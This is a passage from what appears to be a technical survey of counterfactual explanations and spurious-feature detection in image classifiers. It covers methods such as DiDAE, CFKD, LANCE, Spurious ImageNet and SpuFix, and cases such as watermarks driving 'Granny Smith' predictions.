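At a cosine of −0.1, for example, CLEAR removes 20 percent of the opposing part. On a task that changed whether a face was smiling, keeping all of the opposing part gave an FID of 4.47, removing all of it gave 3.66, and CLEAR's partial removal gave 2.18. Of CLEAR's images, 99.6 percent changed the classifier's prediction.

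To keep its edits local, CLEAR uses a heat map of the regions that most affect the classifier's score for the target class. It edits only the largest connected region and copies the original pixels everywhere else. Unlike DiG-IN's mask, this region can include the background, but a shortcut that depends on two separate parts of the image could fall partly outside it.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) aim to change one concept at a time. Their method, DiDAE, converts a picture into the features of a large pretrained network such as CLIP. A "dictionary" lists directions in this feature space, ideally one for each concept, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves the picture's features along one of these directions, as far as the features of real pictures extend, and a diffusion model turns the new features back into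 a picture.

This takes a single calculation instead of a long search. On a synthetic dataset of grey squares, DiDAE made 47.8 counterfactuals per second, compared with 2.4 for FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, and 0.02 to 0.03 for three gradient-based search methods. The advantage was much smaller on microscope images of tissue, where DiDAE made 0.35 per second and the slowest methods made 0.02.

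Oueslati and colleagues instead build the concepts into the diffusion model, so that a user can switch them on and off. Their classifier is also part of the generator. This removes the problem of noisy pictures, but it means the method doesn't explain a separate, existing classifier.

### What makes a good counterfactual

Researchers mostly judge counterfactuals by four criteria.

- *Validity*: the classifier assigns the new picture to the target class.
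- *Sparsity*: the picture changes in few respects, so that a person can see what made the difference.
- *Realism*: the result looks like a real picture.
- *Diversity*: several counterfactuals for one picture show different ways to change the answer.

Many papers require proximity, a small total distance from the original image, in addition to validity. An adversarial example satisfies both but does not explain the classifier's prediction, because its changes have no meaning to a person.

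Sparsity can conflict with validity when a classifier uses several cues. In the earlier example with cows and camels, the best rule gives a cow on grass a 99.4 percent probability of being a cow. Changing only the grass to sand switches the answer to "camel", but with a probability of only 68 percent. Changing only the animal's shape leaves the answer at "cow", also with a probability of 68 percent. A search for a confident "camel" has to change both, so the result no longer shows which cue matters more. Several different counterfactuals would be more informative here than a single one.

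Bender and colleagues measured this conflict on the CelebA portraits, with gender as the misleading cue for blond hair. The table compares DiDAE with SCE, the strongest of the slower methods. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) defines the measure in the first row as the share of counterfactuals that change the answer of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it. Noise that exploits one network's weights should fail this test.

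| Measure | DiDAE | SCE |
|---|---|---|
| Changes both networks' answers | 58.9% | 96.5% |
| Sparsity score | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| Diversity score | 71.8% | 22.8% |

SCE changes the answer far more often, while DiDAE's edits are sparser and more varied. Bender and colleagues warn that some meaningless patterns fool both networks, and they found masks and odd textures on many of SCE's faces. They therefore give more weight to whether training on the counterfactuals repairs the classifier. If an edit changes only the misleading cue, they add the edited image to the training data with its original label. On the portraits, this removed 35.5 percent of the remaining error with DiDAE and 23.4 percent with SCE. SCE did better on the grey squares, with 90.6 percent against 77.0 percent for DiDAE.

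The right criteria also depend on the purpose. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) penalise changes to features they consider spurious, because they want explanations that are useful in the real world. Someone looking for dataset bias needs to see those changes. If a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, a method that keeps the grass and changes the cow will hide that reliance.

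### Biases that the generator adds

A generator has dataset bias from its own training data. If nearly all the boats in that data are on water, the generator may add water whenever it draws a boat, and a viewer can't tell whether the classifier needed the water. The generator can also hide a classifier's shortcut if it can't draw the cue that the shortcut relies on. Boreiko and colleagues worked directly on pixels so that their images would reflect only the classifier.

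Bender and colleagues report that many of DiDAE's edits to ImageNet pictures redrew the whole scene instead of changing one feature. They check each edited picture by running the real classifier on it and measuring whether the intended feature changed. In a test with a planted shortcut, a jet of water that indicated a fireboat, a simplified model of the classifier predicted that 444 edits would change the classifier's answer. Of these, 92 passed both checks. For another direction, only 4 of 309 did. These checks catch failed edits, but they wouldn't catch water that the generator added because of correlations in its own training data.

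A better reply is to treat the generated picture as a hypothesis and test it on real photographs. Augustin and colleagues generated pictures of spoons on wooden tables that CLIP misclassified as "wooden spoon". They then searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of web pictures, for similar real photographs, and CLIP made the same mistake on those.

Using a robust classifier avoids the generator's biases but introduces another, because adversarial training changes which cues a network uses. Augustin and colleagues generated images to make a robust vision transformer and an ordinary one disagree. The robust network gave high confidence to objects with the right outline but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, while the ordinary one gave them almost none. A counterfactual made with a robust network may therefore overstate how much ordinary classifiers rely on shape. To address this, when their counterfactuals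 suggested that a watermark was evidence for "Granny Smith", Boreiko and colleagues added the watermark to real test photographs and ran ordinary classifiers on them.

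## What counterfactual images have revealed about training data

A counterfactual image sometimes contains something that isn't part of the target class. This can be an artifact of how the image was made or a cue that the classifier learned from its training pictures. To find out which, researchers have to look at the training pictures and then test the cue on real photographs.

### Watermarks on Granny Smiths

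Boreiko and colleagues noticed that their counterfactuals for "Granny Smith", a green apple, consistently contained marks that looked like writing. In one example, their adversarially robust ResNet-50 assigned a photograph a 95 percent probability of showing a bell pepper. The counterfactual had text-like marks on it and got 94 percent for "Granny Smith".

Almost none of the class's training photographs show text as part of the scene, so the researchers suspected watermarks, the lettering that photo agencies print across their pictures. They checked the roughly 1,300 training pictures by hand and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarks, but this class seemed to be the only one with so many copies of the same mark.

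The iStockphoto mark can be a strong cue for Granny Smiths even though only 4 percent of Granny Smith pictures have it, because a cue's strength depends on how rare it is in other classes. Suppose 100 pictures in the other 999 classes had the same mark. Then 53 of the 153 marked pictures, or 35 percent, would show Granny Smiths, compared with 0.1 percent of all training pictures.

To test the idea, Boreiko and colleagues added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to ImageNet test photographs. On the bell pepper, the watermark alone changed the robust network's prediction to "Granny Smith", with a probability of 65 percent. They also tested two ordinary networks, which had not been used to make the counterfactuals. Precision is the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of Granny Smith photographs that the network labels correctly.

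| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positives (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% | 14 → 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% | 3 → 22 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% | 3 → 13 |

The paper gives only percentages, but they fit a test set with 30 pictures of the class. A recall of 93.3 percent would be 28 of 30, and a precision of 90.3 percent would be 28 of 31, with 3 false positives. The researchers also used 20,000 pictures to calibrate the networks' confidence, which would leave 30 of the usual 50 pictures per class.

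The effect looks smaller in counts than in percentages. If the test set had 30,000 pictures, the watermark made the ordinary ResNet-50 mislabel at most 22 of the nearly 30,000 non-apple pictures as apples. Precision fell so far because the apple class has only 30 pictures.

The watermark also damages recognition in general because, as Boreiko and colleagues explain, its lines resemble features of other classes, such as bows, safety pins and reels. Even so, a rough comparison suggests that "Granny Smith" gained more false positives than the average class. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the drop in accuracy amounts to about 4,100 extra errors, or 4 per class, while "Granny Smith" gained 19. For Noisy Student, there were about 750 extra errors, less than one per class, and "Granny Smith" gained 10. This supports the original suspicion, especially since lettering looks nothing like an apple. The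 paper reports no test with a different watermark, so other kinds of writing might have the same effect.

Boreiko and colleagues take Noisy Student's errors as a sign that the Google collection it trained on contains similar watermarked apples. They may be right, but the network also trained on ImageNet, whose images may be enough to explain the errors.

### Cages and fingers

Boreiko and colleagues found a second oddity among sharks in the same counterfactuals. Changing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" made a shark appear from the left, but changing it towards "white shark" made only a grid appear. Grids were frequent in counterfactuals for white sharks and absent from those for tiger sharks and hammerheads, so the search method itself doesn't seem to produce them.

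Bars may appear in counterfactual images for "white shark" because many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver with the camera. Adding bars was apparently an easier way to get the robust network to predict "white shark" than adding a shark.

The third case is the tench, a fish that anglers like to pose with. Some counterfactuals for "tench" contained human fingers or faces. Researchers already knew that people appear in many of ImageNet's tench photographs, so this result is mainly a check that the method can find a known cue.

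All three cues also appeared when Boreiko and colleagues measured changes with the l2 norm instead of l1.5. With l1, artefacts covered the pictures and the cues were not visible.

### From a strange picture to a finding

The apple investigation went through three steps, each of which rules out a different mistake.

1. A counterfactual suggests a cue. On its own this is weak evidence, because the search changes many pixels at once and the strange part may have contributed little to the new answer.
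2. The training pictures show whether the cue is more common in the class than elsewhere. This makes the suspicion plausible, but a classifier doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its data.
3. Someone adds the cue to real photographs, or removes it, and measures how the answers of several classifiers change.

Only the watermark went through all three steps. The evidence for cages and fingers stops at the second step and comes from one robust network. Ordinary classifiers may rely on cages more or less than this network does, which could be tested simply by pasting cages into photographs of empty water.

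A heat map of the important regions (a saliency map) is a more common tool for the first step, but it can only highlight what is already in the picture. It could reveal the problem with cages only if someone examined a photograph that contained a cage, whereas the counterfactual search started from an image of a coral reef and drew a cage into it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that heat maps can't mark the absence of something and can miss a reliance on colour or size, which have no particular location.

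Looking at counterfactuals one class at a time is slow, and Boreiko and colleagues left an automatic search to later work. Some of them soon searched ImageNet systematically for such cues.

### Errors that come from the class name

Not every systematic error comes from the training pictures of a class. Augustin and colleagues found a different source with DiG-IN, their method for steering an image generator with a classifier. They looked for pictures on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible about a class y:

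max over x of [ p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x) ],

where x can be any picture that Stable Diffusion is able to generate. These pictures aren't counterfactual explanations in the strict sense, because the search starts from a generated photograph of the class and doesn't try to stay close to it.

Here f was a version of CLIP and g was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It turns each class name into a list of features and picks the name whose features are most similar to the picture's.

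| CLIP's answer | What the picture showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | A waffle |
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge, which ImageNet calls a viaduct |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" against a background of outer space |

In each case, CLIP seems to have matched part of the name, or its separate words, instead of the object the whole name refers to. It also made all four errors on similar real photographs. Augustin and colleagues conclude that the way CLIP represents compound names most likely caused the errors. If so, inspecting ImageNet's photographs of waffle irons would not explain the error for that class, but describing the class more carefully might help.

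They also compared the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer. Both misclassified generated pictures of empty wine glasses, the ConvNeXt as "goblet" and the transformer as "red wine". The transformer's error looks more like dataset bias, since photographs of red wine usually include a glass. In another experiment, they examined an internal feature of a ResNet-50 that earlier researchers had labelled spurious for "fiddler crab". By generating pictures that made the feature stronger or weaker, they identified it with sand.

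Pictures chosen to maximise disagreement can show that a type of error exists, but they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

### What counts as a private photograph

People disagree much more about whether a photograph is private than about whether it shows an apple or a shark, and a dataset's labels can reflect a narrow definition of privacy. Baia and Cavallaro (2025) studied this in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, using counterfactuals in words instead of pictures.

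Their method, DeX, works on a network that represents pictures and text in the same feature space. An AI model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to short tags, such as "nurses", "patient" and "people". DeX then takes every combination of up to three tags and removes it from the photograph's features:

x′ = x − e_c, where e_c is the direction from a neutral phrase such as "a photo of object" to the phrase for combination c.

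If a simple classifier changes its answer from "private" to "public" for x′, the combination counts as an explanation. The method doesn't use an image generator, so it avoids the biases one could add. But people can't look at the result to check that only the intended change was made.

Baia and Cavallaro used DeX to find at least one explanation for 99 percent of the correctly classified private photographs in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92 percent of those in the VISPR dataset. As a control, they added random noise to the features instead, with 200 tries per photograph, comparable to the 175 combinations of up to three tags for a photograph with ten. Noise changed the prediction for 22 percent of the PrivacyAlert photographs and 46 percent of the VISPR photographs. When they required at least 70 percent confidence in the new prediction, these shares fell to 3 and 26 percent, while DeX still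 succeeded for most photographs. The explanations for PrivacyAlert are therefore fairly convincing, but some predictions in VISPR may have changed for reasons largely unrelated to the tags.

Grouping the explanations by topic showed that those for "private" in PrivacyAlert mostly concerned nudity, sexual content and intimate moments, while those in VISPR covered documents, phones, cars with visible number plates and people at various events. A classifier trained only on PrivacyAlert might therefore miss a photograph of a passport.

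DeX failed on a photograph of six people around a table. The language model had left "people" out of the tags, so DeX could remove only objects and activities, such as chairs and conversation. Baia and Cavallaro suggest that for some photographs the presence of people is enough for the label "private". They propose using such findings to make datasets more varied, but they didn't test whether this improves a classifier.

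### Cues that nobody is looking for

The writing on the apples was easy to recognise as out of place, but a person who doesn't know what to look for may miss less obvious cues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well people and explanation methods do in this situation. Part of the problem they found also applies to counterfactual images, which they didn't test.

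They planted a cue in one class of the training pictures, so that they knew what the classifier had learned. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the tasks used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To check that a classifier f relied on the cue for class j, they measured

score = P( f(x with the cue added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

The score is the share of pictures that a classifier moves into the class when someone adds the cue. A classifier counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 85 percent, and as normal if its score was below 10 percent for every cue and class.

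Adebayo and colleagues then compared explanations of the two kinds of classifier. They tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps; concept sensitivity, which measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept the user names; and lists of the training pictures that most influenced an answer. When the researchers knew the cue and could see it, heat maps and concept sensitivity usually revealed it. Both did worse with the blurred background.

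Someone who doesn't know about the cue will often look at explanations for pictures that don't contain it. None of the methods could reliably distinguish classifiers that used the cue from those that didn't on such pictures. Heat maps could also highlight a hospital tag even when the classifier didn't use it.

In one study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some learned in advance which cues might be a problem. Without this warning, none of the explanations helped people notice that a classifier relied on a planted cue. With the warning, only the concept method helped, and only for visible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of whether some explanations can reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation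 method on this task.

Counterfactual images avoid one of these difficulties because the search can add a cue that the starting picture lacks, but they don't help if the viewer fails to recognise the cue. A viewer could easily mistake a slightly blurred background for poor image quality, and an enlarged structure in a tissue sample means little to non-specialists.

The planted cues were also far stronger than the watermark. Based on the inferred counts, the watermark makes the classifier label less than 0.1 percent of other pictures as Granny Smiths, so even the ordinary ResNet-50 would count as normal by Adebayo and colleagues' measure. Boreiko and colleagues could still find the cue because their search raises the classifier's confidence in a class as far as it can, which exposes cues that rarely determine the label of an ordinary photograph. This makes the search sensitive, but it also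 makes a striking counterfactual weak evidence of how much harm a cue does.

### Retraining on the counterfactuals

A counterfactual that reveals a shortcut can also be used as a training example to teach the classifier not to rely on that shortcut. Bender and colleagues call their version of this idea counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It uses SCE, the slower search method from the earlier comparison with DiDAE.

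1. For each training picture, SCE makes a counterfactual that changes the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, compares the two pictures and decides whether the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the counterfactual joins the training set with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

If few of the blond people in a training set are men, a classifier may learn to recognise blond hair partly by gender. A search for an image that this classifier labels "not blond" may then make a blond woman's face more masculine and leave her hair unchanged. The teacher still labels the person blond, so the training set gains an example close to a blond man. The teacher doesn't have to identify the shortcut in advance or label anyone's gender.

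The validation images usually contain the same shortcut, so Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring how often the teacher agrees that a counterfactual has changed the class.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with four other methods on five two-class tasks. "Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to unrelated signals.

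- *Squares*: judge whether a small square is bright or dark. The brightness of the background is the misleading cue.
- *Smiling*: judge whether a person in a portrait is smiling. The cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- *Blond*: judge whether a person is blond. The cue is gender.
- *Tissue*: detect cancer in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images have different colours.
- *Follicles*: sort ovarian follicles by stage of growth. The correct sign is the number of cell layers, but larger follicles also tend to be at a later stage.

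The first four tasks had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue appeared in 98 percent of one class and 2 percent of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half of one class and 2 percent of the other. The researchers left the natural correlation in the follicle data unchanged.

All the methods started from the same biased ResNet-18 for each task. Group DRO, the method from the waterbird experiments, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from every group. P-ClArC finds and removes the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction. The table shows the mean of the four groups' accuracies, in percent.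 A classifier that uses only the cue scores about 50 in the symmetric versions.

| Task | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
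| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. It did not help on the asymmetric tissue images, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Even where it helped, it did not always remove the shortcut. On the symmetric smiling task, the repaired network still misclassified almost half of its worst group.

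The comparison isn't quite even. The other four methods used correct group labels for this table, which people rarely have in practice. CFKD instead used an "oracle" as its teacher, a classifier that the researchers had trained for the same task on balanced data. Anyone with such a classifier could use it directly, so the oracle only makes sense as a stand-in for an expert. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 pictures, the expert would have to judge 4,000 pairs.

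DFR probably did worse than it could have. Its inventors recommend retraining on pictures that the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training pictures. In most tasks it had only 32, and the network already classified most of these perfectly. The smallest groups also had just two validation pictures each, so choosing settings by validation accuracy was partly luck.

The 2026 study's two authors also worked on the 2025 paper, and CFKD's scores are identical to the decimal in the five settings the papers share. The study therefore adds new settings but doesn't independently confirm the original result. DFR's scores differ between the papers by about 9 points on both the tissue and the follicle images, which gives some idea of how much the details of an experiment can affect the scores.

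Bender and colleagues also tested where the gains come from. On the squares, the classifier improved with either a human teacher or the oracle, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The gains therefore depend on the teacher's judgements and not on extra pictures alone. The choice of counterfactual method also matters. On the symmetric tissue images, SCE raised accuracy from 55.3 to 78.7 percent, while three other methods (ACE, DiME and FastDiME) left it unchanged or lowered it.

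CFKD can also work when the cue and the class coincide in every training picture, whereas the other correction methods need at least a few examples that break the pattern. The gain was smaller for a network that starts with better features. With UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, CFKD raised accuracy from 70.6 to 75.2 percent when only a final layer was trained, and DFR reached 73.6 percent.

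Delzer and Bender also tried replacing correct group labels with labels from SpRAy, a program that clusters heat maps in the hope that each cluster reflects a different decision rule. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine settings, and those took a lot of manual work. On the symmetric smiling task, only 20 percent of the pictures it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on that task fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent.

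Some of SpRAy's failures revealed cues that the researchers had not planted. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures and happened to appear only in the healthy class. In the portraits, it grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Even a carefully controlled dataset can therefore contain shortcuts that its makers don't know about.

### LANCE, a test set of generated edits

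Counterfactual explanations start from a change in the classifier's answer and are used to find what in the picture caused it. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) instead starts by changing something in the picture that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the weather, and checks whether the classifier still recognises the object.

An AI model first writes a caption for a test picture. A language model then changes one thing in the caption, and an image generator edits the picture to match. Prabhu and colleagues trained the language model on about 600 examples of such changes, which they had obtained from GPT-3.5. It makes five types of edit. For a hockey puck on a wooden table, it could

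- replace the main subject of the caption, if that isn't the labelled object
- replace another object, for example the wooden table with a marble one
- add or change an adjective, as in "a rustic hockey puck"
- change the background to a busy hockey arena or a thunderstorm
- change the medium, for example from a photograph to a painting.

To keep the label correct, a filter discards captions in which the new words are too close in meaning to the class name. Otherwise, the program could turn a dog into a cat and keep the label "dog". A second check uses CLIP to compare the change in the picture with the change in the caption and discards edits that don't match. The difference between a classifier's accuracy on the original and edited pictures shows how sensitive the classifier is to each type of edit.

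Prabhu and colleagues report consistent drops in accuracy for a varied group of networks trained on ImageNet. In one case, a ResNet-50 correctly recognised a dog sled, but its answer depended heavily on the breed of the dogs. An ordinary test would have counted the original picture as a success without revealing this dependence.

Accuracy can also drop because the edited pictures are flawed or because an edit damages the object itself. CLIP won't catch all of these problems, since it makes systematic errors of its own. LANCE can only change what a caption describes. A caption for a photograph of a Granny Smith would probably mention the apple and the table but not a faint watermark, so LANCE would be unlikely to add or remove one.

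## Spurious ImageNet, a test of reliance on misleading cues

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, which are cues that trigger a class prediction on their own. They then collected photographs that show such cues without the class's object, so researchers can test any ImageNet classifier on these photographs.

One of these cues is the bird feeder. About 15 percent of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds clearly show a feeder, and another 15 percent show part of one.

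### Splitting a logit into components

Neuhaus and colleagues list the features φ_j(x) of a picture x, each multiplied by its weight w_kj for class k:

ψ_k(x) = (w_k1 · φ_1(x), …, w_kD · φ_D(x)).

The logit is the sum of the entries in this list plus a constant b_k. Features that the classifier doesn't use for the class have weights near zero, so they hardly affect the list.

The researchers compute the list for every training image of the class and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If the network uses feeders as evidence for hummingbirds, its lists should differ between images with and without a feeder, and one of the directions may capture that difference.

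Let v_l be the l-th direction, of length 1, ψ̄_k the average list for the class and **1** a list of ones. The pointed brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Component l then contributes

α_l(x) = ⟨**1**, v_l⟩ · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

to the logit, and the whole logit is

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + ⟨**1**, ψ̄_k⟩ + b_k.

The last two terms are the same for every picture, so the components account for all the differences between pictures.

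Suppose a network has only two features, B for a small bird and F for a feeder, each either 0 or 1, and its hummingbird logit is 3B + 2F. Every training picture of the class shows the bird, and 15 percent also show a feeder. The average list of contributions to the logit is then (3, 0.3). Only the feeder varies within the class, so it forms the main component.

| Picture | Feeder component | Bird component | Constant | Logit |
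|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no feeder | −0.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Bird and feeder | 1.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Feeder, no bird | 1.7 | −3 | 3.3 | 2 |

### Finding the cues

In a real network, a component is a direction among 2,048 features, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it represents. To visualise it, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make α_l as large as possible. They used the adversarially robust ResNet-50 from the Granny Smith experiments so that the changes would be meaningful. For the second hummingbird component, the grey image turned into something like a feeder, with no bird.

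The researchers generated pictures for the 128 components with the most variation in each class. They kept the ten that the network gave the highest probability for the class. If the network gives a generated picture of a feeder a high probability for "hummingbird", the feeder alone may be enough to trigger the prediction.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at each of the ten generated pictures, along with the five training pictures in which the component was strongest and heat maps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if

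- the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object
- the five training pictures consistently showed the same thing
- the heat maps mostly highlighted regions outside the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and gave 337 components. A second person reviewed them and rejected 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The review couldn't recover cues that the first person had missed.

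### Salient ImageNet

An earlier search examined single features instead of combinations. For each of 232 classes, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) took the five features that contributed most, on average, to the class's logit. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each feature responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer was used. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious.

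The count is higher partly because the criterion is weaker. A feature counts as spurious if it responds to something other than the object, whether or not that thing alone would trigger the prediction. The workers' majority votes were also sometimes inconsistent. For the class "groom", four features responded to nearly the same pictures, but the workers judged three to be spurious and one to be part of the object.

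This search missed the hummingbird feeder despite the higher count. The invented network shows how a ranking by average contribution can cause such a miss. The bird contributes 3 to the average logit and the feeder only 0.3, so the feeder ranks last, even though it causes all the variation within the class. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the robust network that Singla and Feizi had used, the feeder appeared among the first five components.

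Salient ImageNet also marks which regions of a picture show the object. Singla and colleagues used these masks to test 42 networks. They measured accuracy with random noise everywhere except on the object (C), and again with noise mainly on the object (S). A network that relies on the object should have a high C and a low S. Some networks tolerate any noise well, so the score divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy, a = (C + S)/2:

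relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a)).

For example, a ResNet-50 with C at 52.0 percent and S at 12.1 percent scores 0.62. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers rely more on the surroundings. But noisy pictures look unlike ordinary training data, so a network may fail on them for reasons unrelated to missing cues.

### Photographs of the cue alone

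Neuhaus and colleagues avoided such artificial changes by using real photographs. For each spurious component, they sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by the component's strength, then looked through the top results for pictures without the class object.

The researchers first checked the 625 highest-ranked pictures that the robust network labelled "hummingbird". Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird and were also misclassified by three ordinary networks. Many of the 77 showed red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, and the feeders have flower-like parts, so the cue seems to be partly the feeder and partly the flower. The researchers added feeder photographs from Flickr to their examples. All four networks labelled two examples of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

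Spurious ImageNet covers 100 of the 322 cues, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per cue. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue and not the object. At least two of these four classifiers also had to predict the object's class: the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B.

As with ImageNet-A, this filter puts the four classifiers and similar networks at a disadvantage, and the scores don't measure how often a cue misleads a classifier on unfiltered photographs.

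### The spurious score

For each class, the test compares the 75 cue-only pictures with ImageNet's 50 validation pictures of the real object. The score is the AUC, the chance that a random picture of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a random cue-only picture. A classifier that ignores the cue should score close to 1. The table shows the mean AUC over the 100 classes for some of the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested.

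| Network | Training data | Top-1 accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1K | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1K | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1K | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA | Larger datasets, then 1K | 89.8% | 0.919 |

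Pretraining on ImageNet-21K probably helps because some of the cues are classes there, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A network that has learned to label feeders separately should be less likely to treat them as part of a hummingbird. Some of this benefit disappears when the network is fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. ConvNeXt-L, for example, fell from 0.943 to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the same decline for the Swin transformers, but their figures show an increase, with Swin-B rising from 0.808 to 0.877.

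A high mean AUC can hide failures on individual classes. Even after pretraining, the AUC for classes such as "flagpole" and "bakery" can be as low as 0.5, which means that the classifier does no better than chance at scoring images of the object above images that contain only the cue.

A high AUC for one class can also be misleading, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a network gave every real quill a 95 percent probability of being a "quill" and every picture of handwriting 70 percent, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet the network would label all the handwriting "quill". The pretrained ConvNeXt-L comes close to this, with an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" even though it gives that label to more than 70 percent of the handwriting photographs. For "puck", its AUC is 0.69 and it gives the label to all 75 cue-only photographs. Hockey pucks are tiny or invisible in many pictures,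 so Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network learned to recognize the players and the rink but not the puck itself.

### SpuFix

Splitting the logit into components also suggests a repair. SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people marked as spurious:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l in S_k} max{α_l(x), 0},

where S_k is the set of spurious components for class k. In the invented network, this lowers the logit for a feeder alone from 2 to 0.3 and the logit for a bird with a feeder from 5 to 3.3. A bird without a feeder keeps its logit of 3.

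SpuFix can remove only the part of a cue's effect that exceeds the class average. If 95 percent of the training pictures showed a feeder, the average contribution would be 1.9, and SpuFix would lower the logit for a feeder alone by just 0.1, from 2 to 1.9. It should therefore work best on cues that appear in a minority of a class's pictures.

To repair another network, the program needs to find the matching direction among that network's features. If ψ̃_k is the new network's list, the direction is proportional to

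Σ_s (ψ̃_k(x_s) − average of ψ̃_k) · α_l(x_s),

where the sum runs over the training pictures x_s of the class. Pictures in which the robust network detects a strong feeder component pull the direction towards their own features. This requires no new labels and no retraining.

| Network | Mean AUC before | Mean AUC after | Reduction in wrongly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
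| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.910 | 0.913 | 3% |
| EVA | 0.919 | 0.925 | 7% |

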